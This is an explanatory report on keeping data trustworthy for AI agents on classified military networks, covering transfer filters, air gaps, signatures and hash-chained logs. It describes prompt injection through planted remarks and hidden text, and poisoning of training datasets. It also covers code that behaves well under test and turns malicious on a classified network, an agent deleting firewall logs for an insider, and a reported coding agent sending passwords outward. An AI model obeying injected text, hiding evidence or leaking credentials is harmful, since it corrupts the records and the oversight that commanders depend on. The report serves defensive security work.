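# Data integrity for AI agents on government internal and classified networks

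## What data integrity means for an agent on a closed network

Data has integrity when no person or program has changed or planted it without authority and no fault has corrupted it. Integrity is one of the three goals of computer security, along with confidentiality (only the right people can read the data) and availability (the data is there when they need it). The idea is decades old, but governments now have to apply it to AI agents, which are systems built around a language model (the technology behind chatbots) that plan steps, call software tools and act with little human input. Armed forces have begun to put language models and agents on their own networks, including classified networks with no connection to the internet. This raises the questions of how far anyone can guarantee the integrity of the data these systems read and write, and how much the isolation helps.

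Classified networks developed mainly to protect confidentiality. A marking such as Secret or Top Secret indicates how much damage disclosure would do. It doesn't indicate whether the document is correct, and a mistaken or forged report can carry the same marking as an accurate one. Readers must have the appropriate clearance and a need to know, and intelligence agencies further divide their holdings into compartments to limit what one leak exposes. These controls help integrity indirectly, because fewer people can reach the data to tamper with it.

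The same priority has carried over to AI. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) describes small firms that prepare commercial models for classified work and mostly sell protection against leaks. Their usual concern is that an analyst who works on Iraq could have an AI assistant that also answers questions about covert sources in China. One of the firms does look for errors and hallucinations, the false statements that models make up. But keeping compartments separate does not protect an agent from inaccurate documents in a compartment it is allowed to read.

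A hypothetical readiness agent runs on a Secret-level military network. Every night it reads maintenance records, supply messages and public reports that staff have imported from outside, then writes a table of which units are ready. MeriTalk reported a similar hypothetical from Garrett Lee, a sales executive at the software company Broadcom, in which someone asks an AI system with access to maintenance, supply, equipment and deployment data which units will struggle over the next 60 days. Lee was concerned that the answer could be more sensitive than any document behind it, which is again a concern about secrecy. A commander reading the table would worry instead about whether it is correct.

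### Four questions about one record

Data integrity for an agent involves four separate questions: whether the data has been changed (alteration), who produced it (origin), whether what it says is correct (truth), and whether it is allowed to steer what the agent does (influence). There can be a problem with any one of these and not the other three. One example is a record in which a mechanic reports that truck 14 has a new gearbox and is fit for use.

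Suppose the mechanic mistyped the part number, and a clerk who isn't authorized to edit the record corrects it in the database. Both people's names are in the log, the contents are now accurate, and the agent uses the record only for the status of one truck. The only failure is the unauthorized alteration, but it is still a serious breach because the same access would have let the clerk change "unfit" to "fit".

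Now suppose that all nine people in the workshop share a login. The entry is accurate and unchanged, and the agent uses it properly. But integrity fails on origin, because nobody can establish which of the nine wrote the entry, or whether the writer worked there at all.

Truth is a separate requirement. Suppose the mechanic logs in under a personal account and reports in good faith that truck 14 passed its test, but actually tested truck 41. The record is intact, its author is known, and a mechanic's status entry is what the agent should rely on, but the entry is false. Inspecting the file won't reveal the error, so somebody has to look at the truck or find another record that conflicts with this one.

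Influence is the least familiar of the four. This time the record is intact, its author is known and every fact in it is correct, but the mechanic has added a remark saying that all the company's trucks are back, so the company should be listed as ready. Readiness also depends on crews, fuel and ammunition, and in this example only the company's commander may declare it. If the agent lists the company as ready because of the remark, it has used a maintenance record to make a decision that belongs to the commander. An attacker who plants such a remark is using prompt injection, which exploits a model's tendency to treat text in its data as an instruction.

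A fix for one of these failures may not help with another. A mathematical seal that proves a record is unchanged will protect the truck 41 result as well as it protects a correct one.

### The parts of an agent

Where these failures can enter depends on how an agent is put together. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that cyber agencies from the other Five Eyes countries co-wrote, describes a language model surrounded by tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows, with privileges that determine what the whole can do. For the readiness agent, the parts and the traffic through them would look like this:

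| Part | In the readiness agent | Data coming in | Data going out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | A commercial language model on the network's own servers | Training text, before delivery; afterwards, everything in its input | Draft text and requests to use tools |
| Tools | A query to the maintenance database; a program that writes the table | Query results and error messages | Queries and finished rows of the table |
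| Retrieval store | A searchable library of supply messages and imported public reports | New documents, as people or programs file them | Passages that match a search, which go to the model |
| Memory | Notes from earlier nights | Whatever the agent saves | The same notes, back in the model's input |
| Permissions | Read access to the sources, write access to one table | None | None; they limit what the other parts can reach |

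The model itself is an import that is easy to overlook. It is a large file of numbers that a company produced by training on large amounts of text, so some of the agent's data entered it long before it reached the network. The model may therefore already be poisoned when it is imported.

In the retrieval systems that German described, software first cleans up an organisation's files and indexes them by meaning, so that a search can find a related passage even when the wording differs. When an analyst asks for the latest count of warships in the Persian Gulf, the system searches this library and adds the passages it finds to the model's input alongside the question, and the model composes an answer from them. Many such systems then erase the exchange so that the model never retains the secrets. This design is sound for confidentiality, but integrity then depends largely on the library, because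 anyone who can add a document to it may be able to shape the answer without touching the model.

An agent's permissions determine how far a fault can spread. The Australian Signals Directorate illustrates this with a procurement agent that has broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over one minor tool in its workflow gains the agent's full access and can modify contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because every action runs under the trusted agent's identity. The readiness agent can write to only one table, so it could corrupt only that table, though other people and programs may copy from it.

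### Tiers of government network

The US military runs separate networks for different levels of secrecy. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* (2026) distinguishes the three best known. NIPRNet is unclassified and connects to the internet. SIPRNet handles information classified up to Secret, and JWICS handles top-secret material. Both classified networks are air-gapped, meaning they are physically or logically separated from the internet and from less trusted networks. When data moves between two networks, practitioners call the less classified one the low side and the more classified one the high side.

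Cloud services follow a parallel scale of Impact Levels. Level 5 is the highest authorisation for sensitive but unclassified data (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Level 6 covers secret data, and Level 7 is a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems (Breaking Defense, 2026, *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*). The readiness agent would run on SIPRNet or in a Level 6 cloud. An announcement about "military AI" can refer to any of these tiers, and the tier determines how isolated the system is.

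### What is in use, and where

Most of the visible activity is unclassified. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal for its whole workforce, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. ChatGPT and Grok joined it on August 31, 2026, and all three are cleared for Impact Level 5. In March, Kelly (2026), a Google vice president, announced a tool that lets staff build their own agents on the portal for unclassified tasks by describing them in ordinary language.

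Official counts of agents on the GenAI.mil portal are large and hard to interpret. *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), reported in May that the portal had over 1.3 million users, who had deployed "hundreds of thousands of agents" in five months. By July there were 1.7 million users and more than 100,000 custom agents, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026). Yet in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), an official complained in September that they could not build agents on GenAI.mil or connect it to an email inbox. Both accounts can be true if most of the agents counted are chat assistants with a fixed set of instructions and documents, and few can act on other systems. Such assistants can mislead their users but cannot write to official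 records.

The Army has reported more concrete results. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, said an agent his team built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk. Another agent, for the White House's World Cup task force, shortened a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. Hetrick's team works with both GenAI.mil and the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for intelligence and targeting, so the platform alone doesn't show which tier these agents run on. Both figures measure speed, but a commander would also want to know how often the faster report is wrong.

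Army Cyber Command has gone further and uses agents on the Army's part of the military network for work such as network analysis. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October that a human still checks all of the agents' work and that the command will gradually give them more autonomy, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026).

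Language models have been used on classified networks for some time. Anthropic's Claude was part of the Maven software there until a dispute between the Pentagon and the company over limits on military use. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American in *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that this deployment was more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent. It ran on top of existing software in tightly controlled places and was not connected to anything that could, for example, issue a weapon command. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told Vincent that all of the Maven work had moved to other companies' models by September 2026. The Army's CamoGPT can also process classified information on SIPRNet, according to the Special Operations Association of America's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*.

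Much of the rest had only been announced when officials last described it. On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to deploy their AI at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Breaking Defense found that some of the contracts were still unfinished that day, and the Pentagon did not say when the models would be available. Two months later, Senator Elizabeth Warren complained in a letter to the defense secretary that the department had provided no meaningful details of the testing and safeguards. She asked, among other things, how the department compares the accuracy of different companies' models for a given task (Warren, 2026).

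Agent Network, a battle management and targeting project, is the closest in design to the readiness agent. The Department of War announced its launch in June 2026 in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. Its agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and use the findings to give commanders options within seconds, while commanders keep every decision. Testing is due to continue through development and fielding, so the launch is not evidence that the finished capability works. Leaving the decision to a commander is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds if the options rest on bad data, because someone with seconds to choose has little time to check the underlying records.

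ExecutiveGov reported that in October the deputy secretary ordered a pilot of AI tools to help classify and declassify documents, with a limited capability due within 180 days. If the pilot meets its goals, the system will become the department's single authoritative reference for original classification decisions. An error in that reference would carry into document markings and affect every control that relies on them.

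In its January strategy, the Department of War (2026) ordered that AI models reach personnel "at all classification levels" and that the newest models be deployed within 30 days of their public release. A classified network that keeps to that schedule will import a new model many times over an agent's working life. Oversight may not keep up with these changes. In *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), a defence intelligence security official told Defense One that tracking how every agent performs is already a major challenge.

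### Four sources of failure

Outside attackers, insiders, suppliers and the agent's own errors can introduce bad data into what an agent reads or writes, and isolating the network protects against some of these more than others.

A closed network helps most against outside attackers, who can try to break into an open network from anywhere in the world. In November 2026 several news organisations reported a breach of Cloud One, the Air Force's cloud platform. The Pentagon replied that its systems were secure but did not specifically deny the breach, according to Khaleej Times' *US military says cyber systems secure after reports of Air Force hack* (2026). The coverage focused on what the attack might have exposed. For an agent that reads from such a platform, it would matter more whether the intruder could also change anything.

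Insiders already have access to a closed network. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that installs security patches across an organisation. A malicious employee asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent's permissions allow both, so it complies and the evidence is lost. An insider need not be malicious. WIRED reported in October 2026 that an Accenture contractor had connected a personal AI coding agent to a Pentagon system on NIPRNet, where it ran for about two months with administrative access and appears to have sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. Accenture said that an independent investigation had found the allegations to be without merit. There is no indication that anyone reached a classified network this way, but The Vanguard USA's *Contractor's Claude agent ran on a DOD network, WIRED says* (2026) reports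 that developers often test tools on NIPRNet before moving them to SIPRNet or JWICS. Code that behaves well in those tests could behave differently once it is on a classified network.

Suppliers build and maintain systems that the network's owners cannot build themselves and often cannot evaluate. ProPublica described an arrangement in which foreign engineers serviced the federal cloud while American escorts watched. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who helped develop the arrangement, said that if somebody ran a script with a harmless name that did something malicious, the escorts would have no idea. He added that such a person could disrupt only a limited range of systems. An air gap narrows a supplier's live access, but the supplier's software still has to be brought onto the network.

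An agent can damage data through its own errors, without any adversary. A software founder told Defense One that one company's agent wiped a live production database. Less obvious errors can do more harm to a record because nobody notices them. Suppose the readiness agent reads "mission capable" where a mechanic wrote "partially mission capable". The mechanic's entry is correct, intact and from a known author, and the agent was right to rely on it, but the agent's table is wrong. Other agents and officers may take that table as fact the next morning. An air gap does not prevent this kind of mistake.

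## How outside data reaches an isolated network

An air gap cuts a network's live connections to the outside, but the people who use the network still need outside information. Their servers need software updates, and their analysts need intelligence feeds, imagery and other sensor data, reports from allies, and public news. The readiness agent's supply messages may start on other networks, and its public reports all come from the internet. AI adds to this traffic because the models must also be brought in. Accenture Federal Services (2026) announced in December that it was bringing one company's models to a national security customer's air-gapped systems.

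Data can cross an air gap in only two ways, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019). Someone can carry it on removable media such as a USB drive or a disc, or it can pass through a cross-domain solution, an approved system that inspects data and passes it between networks of different classification. A USB drive briefly connects the two networks, often without filtering or a detailed log. A cross-domain solution blocks everything by default and lets through only what matches rules its owners set beforehand.

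In the United States, an office of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the security requirements for these systems and oversees their testing, according to the NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*. Testing is slow, and AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, reported that its own transfer system spent months in laboratory assessment before joining the list that military sites can choose from. The NSA keeps its detailed standards on the government's internal Intelink service, but Australia and New Zealand publish manuals that explain what the filters do.

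### One file from the low side to the high side

Suppose a truck gearbox maker publishes a PDF service bulletin on its website stating that gearboxes from one production batch need an inspection every 14,000 kilometres. A supply officer wants the readiness agent to have this information and submits the file for transfer from the low side to the high side. Transfer designs differ in the order of the steps, and some repeat a step on both sides of the link.

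The file first crosses a one-way link, usually a device called a data diode. A common version is an optical fibre with only a transmitter on the low side and only a receiver on the high side, so no signal can travel back. Most internet traffic relies on the receiver to confirm what has arrived, which is impossible here, so the system ends the original connection and resends the contents in a simpler protocol that expects no reply. This also blocks attacks that depend on the original network traffic. The diode prevents secrets from leaking out through the channel that brings documents in, but it does not examine the file, so a malicious PDF can still get through.

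A filter then checks the format. It reads the contents to confirm that the file is a PDF, since anyone can rename a program to end in ".pdf". GCSB's *Content Filtering* (2025), part of the security manual from New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, requires classified systems to block any file type that isn't on a permitted list. With structured data, the filter can also check that a number contains only digits, that a text isn't too long and that a value is within its expected range. It would reject a supply message that gives a truck 900 wheels. The open-source project Smooks (2021) describes a similar filter for military imagery, which unpacks each file, compares it with the expected format, repacks it and sets failures aside for a person. The gearbox bulletin is mostly free text, so it has few fields to check.

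The next step is to rebuild the file, a process called content disarm and reconstruction. Software takes the PDF apart, discards whatever doesn't conform to the PDF specification, and assembles a clean copy. It should also extract any embedded files and treat each one the same way. Some systems convert the document to another format, for example from PDF to plain text, and GCSB considers this more secure than removing suspicious parts from the original. Rebuilding can defeat attacks that nobody has seen before, because the software doesn't have to recognise a malicious script to leave it out. But rebuilding also changes the file's bytes, so the filter has to check any digital signature from the manufacturer before this step.

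Conversion can remove hidden text or pass it on to the agent, depending on the method. Suppose someone has added a sentence to the bulletin in white letters on a white background. Turning the pages into images would lose the sentence, but extracting the plain text would leave it among the visible sentences, where the agent would read it like any other.

A malware scan compares the file with known malicious code. Some systems also open the file in a detonation chamber, an isolated computer on which software monitors what the file does. GCSB recommends using several scanning engines with up-to-date lists, because one may detect malware that another misses. Scans are weakest against new code. A scanner on the high side may also have an outdated list of known threats, because updates have to be imported and may arrive late.

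A person may then decide whether to release the file. In New Zealand, someone other than the sender must approve anything that a filter has flagged as suspicious. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Data transfers* (2026) requires staff who import data by hand to scan it for malicious and active content, and to quarantine whatever fails until someone reviews it. Under rules like these, a file with a clean scan can enter without anyone reading it. The Australian rules are stricter for exports, which makes sense for protecting secrets. An authorised person or service must review and digitally sign everything that leaves a Secret or Top Secret system.

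Reading every import would help only up to a point. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that reviewers are unreliable at finding hidden content without technical help, and that they can get worse as the material becomes longer or more frequent. Reviewers also need to know the subject. Someone who knows nothing about gearboxes can confirm that the bulletin looks normal but not that its contents are correct, much as the escorts in ProPublica's investigation could watch foreign engineers work without understanding what they did.

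Finally, the system delivers the bulletin to the high side and logs the transfer, and indexing software adds the bulletin to the library that the agent searches. Australia's rules call for a full check of the transfer logs on Secret and Top Secret systems at least monthly. An agent that runs every night could use a bad document about 30 times before then. The check is meant to find people who abuse their transfer privileges, so it could easily miss an inaccurate document that an officer imported in good faith.

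### Why filters cannot judge what a document says

If an attacker changed the bulletin on the manufacturer's website before the supply officer downloaded it, so that it gave the inspection interval as 40,000 kilometres instead of 14,000, the readiness agent would count trucks as ready that are long overdue for inspection. Both versions of the bulletin are valid PDFs of the same length, and neither contains a script or a virus. A filter that only checks the file against format rules would pass both or reject both. To tell them apart, it would need a second source of information about the gearbox, which would probably be another import.

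The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes the purpose of rebuilding a file as changing the underlying data while leaving the business information intact, so that the new file means the same as the old one. A successful rebuild therefore produces a clean file that still contains any false information that was in the original.

Manipulative sentences get through for a related reason. GCSB requires classified systems to block executables and active content, which means programs, scripts and other file content that a computer would run. This rule depends on a clear distinction between content that does something and content that people only read, and language models blur that distinction. A sentence telling whoever compiles readiness tables to count these trucks as ready does nothing in a PDF reader, but a model might follow it. Filters can search for forbidden keywords, but an attacker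 can phrase the same request in many ways. A second language model at the boundary could check the text's meaning, but the same sentence might mislead it too, and it would have no more information about the gearbox than the first model.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises owners to limit the types of data they let through, because confidence in the checks falls as the data becomes more complex. This conflicts with the main reason for using a language model, its ability to read long documents in ordinary prose. Sometimes the data can be simplified before it is sent. The supply officer could send the bulletin's content as a short form with a part number and an interval in kilometres, and the filter could reject anything else. The form would leave no room for a hidden instruction. A range check would catch an interval of 4 million kilometres, but it might still accept 40,000, even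 if that figure were wrong.

### Agent.btz and Stuxnet

The best-known infection of US classified networks arrived on a USB drive. William Lynn, then the deputy defense secretary, described it in *Defending a New Domain*, a 2010 *Foreign Affairs* article. In 2008 someone inserted an infected drive into a US military laptop at a base in the Middle East. A foreign intelligence agency had put malicious code on the drive. The code, which security researchers call Agent.btz, copied itself onto a US Central Command network and spread undetected through classified and unclassified systems. Lynn wrote that it created a position from which data could go to servers under foreign control, but he did not say that any classified data left.

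Ellen Nakashima reported in the *Washington Post* in 2011 that the first sign of the malicious program was a signal from inside the classified network, where it was trying to send messages back to its maker. The military banned removable drives in November 2008 and allowed limited use again in early 2010.

Stuxnet targeted the equipment that controlled centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, and it needed no stolen data to succeed. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011), by Nicolas Falliere, Liam O Murchu and Eric Chien of the security company Symantec, concluded that the target computers probably had no internet connection and that a contractor or an insider may have brought the program in, perhaps unknowingly and perhaps on a removable drive. Stuxnet's designers had prepared for the lack of a connection by building everything it needed for sabotage into the program. Infected machines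 on the same local network could also pass updates to one another.

Once inside, Stuxnet looked for a particular arrangement of industrial equipment and sabotaged only systems that matched. It changed the speed of their motors and hid the altered code from engineers who inspected the controllers. Ralph Langner, a German control-system specialist, found in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) that an earlier version attacked the valves instead. That version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop during the attack, so the plant appeared to operators to be running normally. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges around the time of the attacks. Analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security considered Stuxnet a plausible cause but could not prove it.

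The two cases suggest that an air gap is a weaker defence against sabotage than against theft. A thief has to get data out, and Agent.btz was discovered because it tried to. Stuxnet could do its damage without contacting its makers, and the same is true of a false document in an agent's library. The replayed readings also closely parallel the readiness agent's problem, because the operators were relying on data from inside their own isolated plant.

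### The Accenture contractor's agent

Software can also reach a classified network from a less protected one where developers wrote or tested it. In the disputed Accenture case, a contractor's personal coding agent reportedly ran for about two months on a less protected network, the unclassified NIPRNet. Vittoria Elliott, citing unnamed sources, reported the case in WIRED on October 29, 2026, and identified the agent as Anthropic's Claude Code. Several intelligence agencies use the system it ran on, which holds sensitive but unclassified information.

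According to WIRED's source, the contractor gave the agent login details so it could write code and set up cloud servers (Constantin, 2026, *Accenture contractor's Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network*). This gave the agent a way around the normal login controls, and it saved the code it wrote into the system. The agent appears to have sent passwords and a network map to an outside website that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had flagged as high risk. A flaw in that site could let attackers feed instructions to a coding agent, though IBTimes UK notes that there is no public evidence that anyone exploited it in this case.

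Accenture said the allegations are without merit, citing what it called a thorough and independent investigation, and that it complied fully with its legal and contractual obligations. It did not name the investigators or say whether it denies that the connection took place. The Pentagon declined to comment on its networks. WIRED's sources also said that Accenture did not at first report the incident to the government, although nobody has publicly established that the 72-hour reporting rule for contractors applied. Even if WIRED's account is entirely correct, no air gap failed, and the reporting does not show a breach of the classified networks SIPRNet or JWICS.

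The code threatens integrity, whereas the passwords mainly threaten secrecy. The Vanguard USA quotes Jake Williams, a former NSA hacker, as telling WIRED that code could run normally on NIPRNet and then "do something malicious and undisclosed in a SIPR network". Such code could stay harmless until it detected a sign of its surroundings, such as a machine name or the lack of an internet connection. Even thorough testing on NIPRNet would miss the malicious behavior because the trigger would be absent. Stuxnet's search for its target shows that the technique works. Williams was describing a risk, and there is no evidence that the code in this case behaved that way or that anyone moved it to a classified network.

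### What isolation achieves and what it costs

Isolation still makes an attack much harder. An attacker trying to reach SIPRNet needs an insider, a supplier, a careless person with a USB drive, or a file that staff will choose to import. The risk from imported files is the easiest to underestimate. If the readiness agent's library takes in public reports, anyone who can publish a report that a supply officer finds useful has a small chance of getting the agent to read their text.

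Attackers also learn less from their attempts. Someone who plants a misleading report on the web to fool a public chatbot can question the chatbot and revise the report based on its answer. Against the readiness agent, the same attacker might never find out whether anyone imported the report. But the agent's underlying model is a commercial product, so the attacker can test the report on the public version. The Pentagon's order to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release makes it easier to guess which version to use. These tests would be imperfect because the attacker doesn't have the agent's instructions or the other documents in its library.

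The protection against theft is stronger but incomplete, because many isolated networks also export data. There are practically unlimited ways to hide a message inside an ordinary file, so the Australian Cyber Security Centre says that a cross-domain solution handling complex files can reduce such leaks but is unlikely to eliminate the risk.

Isolation slows patching because each fix has to cross the gap before anyone can install it. Defense One (2026) reported in May that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wanted to use Anthropic's Mythos model to find and fix flaws in government and private systems before adversaries had the same ability. The delay leaves isolated networks less time to do that. Patches also usually contain programs, which GCSB's filtering rules block from classified networks, so they need an exception or a separate route. A filter can't rebuild a program as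 freely as a PDF without risking that it will stop working. Administrators therefore have to rely largely on the supplier's signature and their own tests, but testing leaves a known flaw open for longer.

People on a classified network may also trust imported data too much. They know that their colleagues have clearances and that files have been through a filter, so they may assume that someone has also checked what the files say. On the public web, a careful reader might have compared the gearbox bulletin with another source. Once imported, the bulletin sits in a library beside official supply messages, although the import process never checked whether 40,000 kilometres was right. Cleaning the file can make this worse. GCSB recommends removing document properties and other metadata, which may include the author and the date. Unless the import system records separately where the bulletin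 came from, neither the agent nor the commander who reads its table will be able to tell that the figure came from a public website.

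## Proving that data has not been altered: hashes, signatures and trusted hardware

The import process checks a file only once. The file may then stay in storage for months, and administrators, other programs and intruders may be able to edit it there. Cryptography can make any edit detectable, with more certainty than any filter or human reviewer can provide, but it can't prevent the edit.

### Hashes, signatures and append-only logs

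A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. SHA-384, for example, produces 384 bits, usually written as 96 characters. Stern (2026), who leads the NSA's work on quantum resistance, lists it among the functions approved for national security systems. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing one letter of a maintenance record gives a completely different hash. Some files must share a hash, because there are more possible files than hashes. But with an ordinary computer, finding a second file to match a given hash would take about 2<sup>384</sup> attempts, and finding any two files that match each other would take about 2<sup>192</sup>, both far too many to carry out.

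A hash stored next to a record catches accidental damage but not an attacker, who can edit the record and then replace the hash too. A digital signature also detects deliberate changes. The mechanic has two mathematically linked keys, a private key that stays on a smart card and a public key that anyone may have. Signing software hashes the record and uses the private key to compute a signature from the hash. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches this exact record, but can't use that key to sign a different one. A certificate, which is a statement signed by an office called a certificate authority, ties the public key to the mechanic's name. If all nine people in the workshop share one card, the signature doesn't show which of them signed the record, just as their shared login doesn't show which of them was logged in.

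Signatures protect records one at a time, so they don't reveal that a record is missing. An append-only log does. For each new entry, the log computes a chain value from the previous chain value and the entry itself:

c<sub>n</sub> = H(c<sub>n−1</sub> ‖ e<sub>n</sub>)

Here H is the hash function, e<sub>n</sub> is the new entry, c<sub>n−1</sub> is the previous chain value, and ‖ joins the two end to end. The latest chain value therefore depends on every entry before it and on their order.

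### One maintenance record, from signing to tampering

On Monday a mechanic fits a new gearbox to truck 14 and signs an entry that gives the part number as 4471 and lists the truck as fit. On Tuesday the workshop supervisor notices that the number should be 4417. The database keeps the original and adds a corrected version, which includes the hash of the original and which the supervisor signs. On Wednesday the mechanic finds an oil leak and signs an entry that lists the truck as unfit. The log now looks like this, with invented chain values cut to four characters:

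| Entry | Contents | Signer | Chain value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New gearbox, part 4471; fit | Mechanic | 7c1e |
| 2 | Part number corrected to 4417; fit | Supervisor | b902 |
| 3 | Oil leak; unfit | Mechanic | 3fd8 |

Each night, before the readiness agent sees the record, the program that fetches it checks every signature against the signer's public key. It confirms that each certificate was valid and that the signer had authority to make that kind of entry. It then recomputes the hash chain and compares the last value with a copy on a separate system. Ordinary software has to do these checks, because a language model that reads "signature verified" in a document can't tell whether anyone checked the signature.

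Suppose that on Thursday an intruder wants truck 14 to count as ready. Changing "unfit" to "fit" in entry 3 fails because the mechanic's signature no longer matches the text. Deleting entry 3 is a better attack, because the two remaining entries have valid signatures and the newer one lists the truck as fit. A program that checked only signatures would accept them, but the chain now ends in b902, which does not match the separate copy, 3fd8.

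An intruder who controls the log server could change an entry and then recompute the whole chain to make it consistent again. Only the copy held elsewhere would then reveal the change. That copy could be on another office's server or on paper in a safe, as long as the same person can't change both the copy and the log. If the log server sends out a copy every evening, an intruder can still rewrite anything that arrived since the last one. Whoever controls the server might also show different chains to different readers, who would only find out by comparing their latest values.

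Large logs usually arrange their hashes in a tree. The software hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one value is left at the top. A reader can confirm that an entry belongs to a log of a million entries using only 20 other hashes. This suits a classified network because the reader doesn't need access to the other records.

When all the checks pass, the fetching program has confirmed that the holders of particular keys signed exactly these entries, and that nobody has changed or removed any of them since the last copy of the chain value left the server. The signatures prove where the entries came from only as long as the keys are safe. The checks don't show whether an entry is true or how it might influence an agent, so the truck 41 mix-up and the remark about the whole company would both pass.

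A failed check shows that something changed, but the workshop can't recover the original from its hash, so it also needs a backup.

### What the May 2025 guidance asks for

In May 2025, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published *AI Data Security* with the NSA, the FBI, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partners in Britain and New Zealand. *AI Data Security* sets out how to apply these tools to AI. It recommends a signed provenance database with an append-only ledger of changes, so that no single party can manipulate the data without leaving a trace. The original data should have a signature, and whoever revises it should sign the revision. For data used to train or adjust a model, it recommends signature algorithms that can withstand quantum computers.

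An organisation should sign datasets when it receives them, and check hashes to detect changes during storage and transfer. Before a training run, the software should verify the database's certificate. If that check fails, the agencies advise aborting the run and auditing the whole database to find out what changed. Following this advice is expensive, since training can tie up costly hardware for weeks, but removing the effect of bad data from a finished model is harder than keeping the data out.

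Most of this concerns training, but the readiness agent mainly reads records that arrive after its model has been trained. The same checks work on those records, but stopping everything when one fails may be the wrong response. If one failed signature cancelled the nightly table, anyone able to corrupt a single record could leave the commander without a table. It would be safer for the fetching program to withhold the failed record, list that truck's status as unknown and alert a person. Stopping would make more sense if many records failed at once or the chain value didn't match.

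The guidance also acknowledges that organisations may need to delete old material, which an append-only database is designed to prevent. The problem is more serious on classified networks, where administrators have to remove a Top Secret paragraph everywhere if someone puts it into a Secret system by mistake. One solution is to keep the records in ordinary storage and only their hashes in the log. Administrators can then delete the paragraph, and the log still shows that a record existed and who signed it. The hash should cover random data as well as the text, because otherwise someone could discover a short secret by hashing guesses until one matched.

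### An attack that hashes stop

Some large collections of training images are lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the images separately. In split-view poisoning, an attacker buys domain names on the list that have expired and puts different images at the old addresses. Anyone who later downloads from those addresses gets the attacker's images instead of the ones the list's compilers saw.

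According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, about $1,000 often buys an attacker control of enough of a dataset to poison it effectively, and about $60 can be enough for some datasets, such as COYO-700M. Their guidance draws on research published in 2023 by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues.

Hashes defeat this attack. The compilers store a hash of each image with its address, and the developer's software discards any download that doesn't match. An attacker who owns the domain would still need a harmful image with the same hash as the original. The software also discards some harmless images, because a picture's hash changes even if the website only resizes it.

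This defence works only if the compilers record the hash before an attacker changes the data. Wikipedia takes snapshots of its contents at known times, so someone can make false edits just before a snapshot, too late for other editors to correct them. According to the guidance, attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. Checking the snapshot against its hash would not reveal the false edits, because they were already there when the hash was computed. Pages that software collects from the open web may have no trusted original to hash.

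The altered gearbox bulletin is a similar case. A hash taken when the supply officer downloaded it would detect only later changes, and the attacker had already altered the bulletin by then. A signature from the manufacturer would have exposed the change if the manufacturer had kept its signing key off the web server that the attacker broke into.

### Keeping the proof attached as data moves

Any change to a signed file invalidates its signature, even when another system has a legitimate need to convert, label or split the file. A transfer system that rebuilds a file can first check the manufacturer's signature, then sign a statement that it received a file with one hash and produced a file with another. Readers on the high side can use that statement to trace the new file back to the original. But they now have to trust the transfer system as well as the manufacturer, because a faulty conversion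 would still carry a valid signature.

Labels need the same protection as contents. A marking such as "Secret, releasable to Australia" is of little use if someone can move it from one document to another. NATO's STANAG 4774 defines the format of a confidentiality label, including fields for the security policy, the classification and categories such as who may receive the data. STANAG 4778 defines how to bind a label to its data, whether in the same file or a separate one. The US intelligence community's Trusted Data Format packages a payload (the data) with assertions (statements about the data, such as how to handle it).

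With a cryptographic binding, one signature covers both the label and the hash of the data, so changing either makes signature verification fail. Both systems also allow weaker bindings without a signature, so software that relies on the labels has to check which kind it has received. Even the strongest binding only proves that the label is the one somebody attached, and that label may be wrong whether a person or an AI system chose it.

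These formats don't by themselves protect the passages an agent retrieves. Indexing software cuts documents into passages, so the agent may receive three sentences from a 40-page report. The signature covers the whole report and can't be checked against three sentences alone. The software can look up the passage in the signed original before passing it on. Alternatively, it can hash each passage separately and arrange the hashes in a tree, with a signature on the top value. If it does neither, anyone who can edit the index can change what the agent reads without altering the signed originals.

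Photographs and other media can carry content credentials, which are signed metadata recording who made a file, which tools they used and how it was later edited. Credentials are useful for imported material because they travel with the file, so the organisations exchanging it don't need a shared database. A credential could show that a news photograph came from a particular agency and was later cropped. According to the guidance, this metadata alone can't establish whether the content is true. A transfer system that strips metadata from imports has to verify the credentials and record the result before removing them.

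### How long a signature lasts

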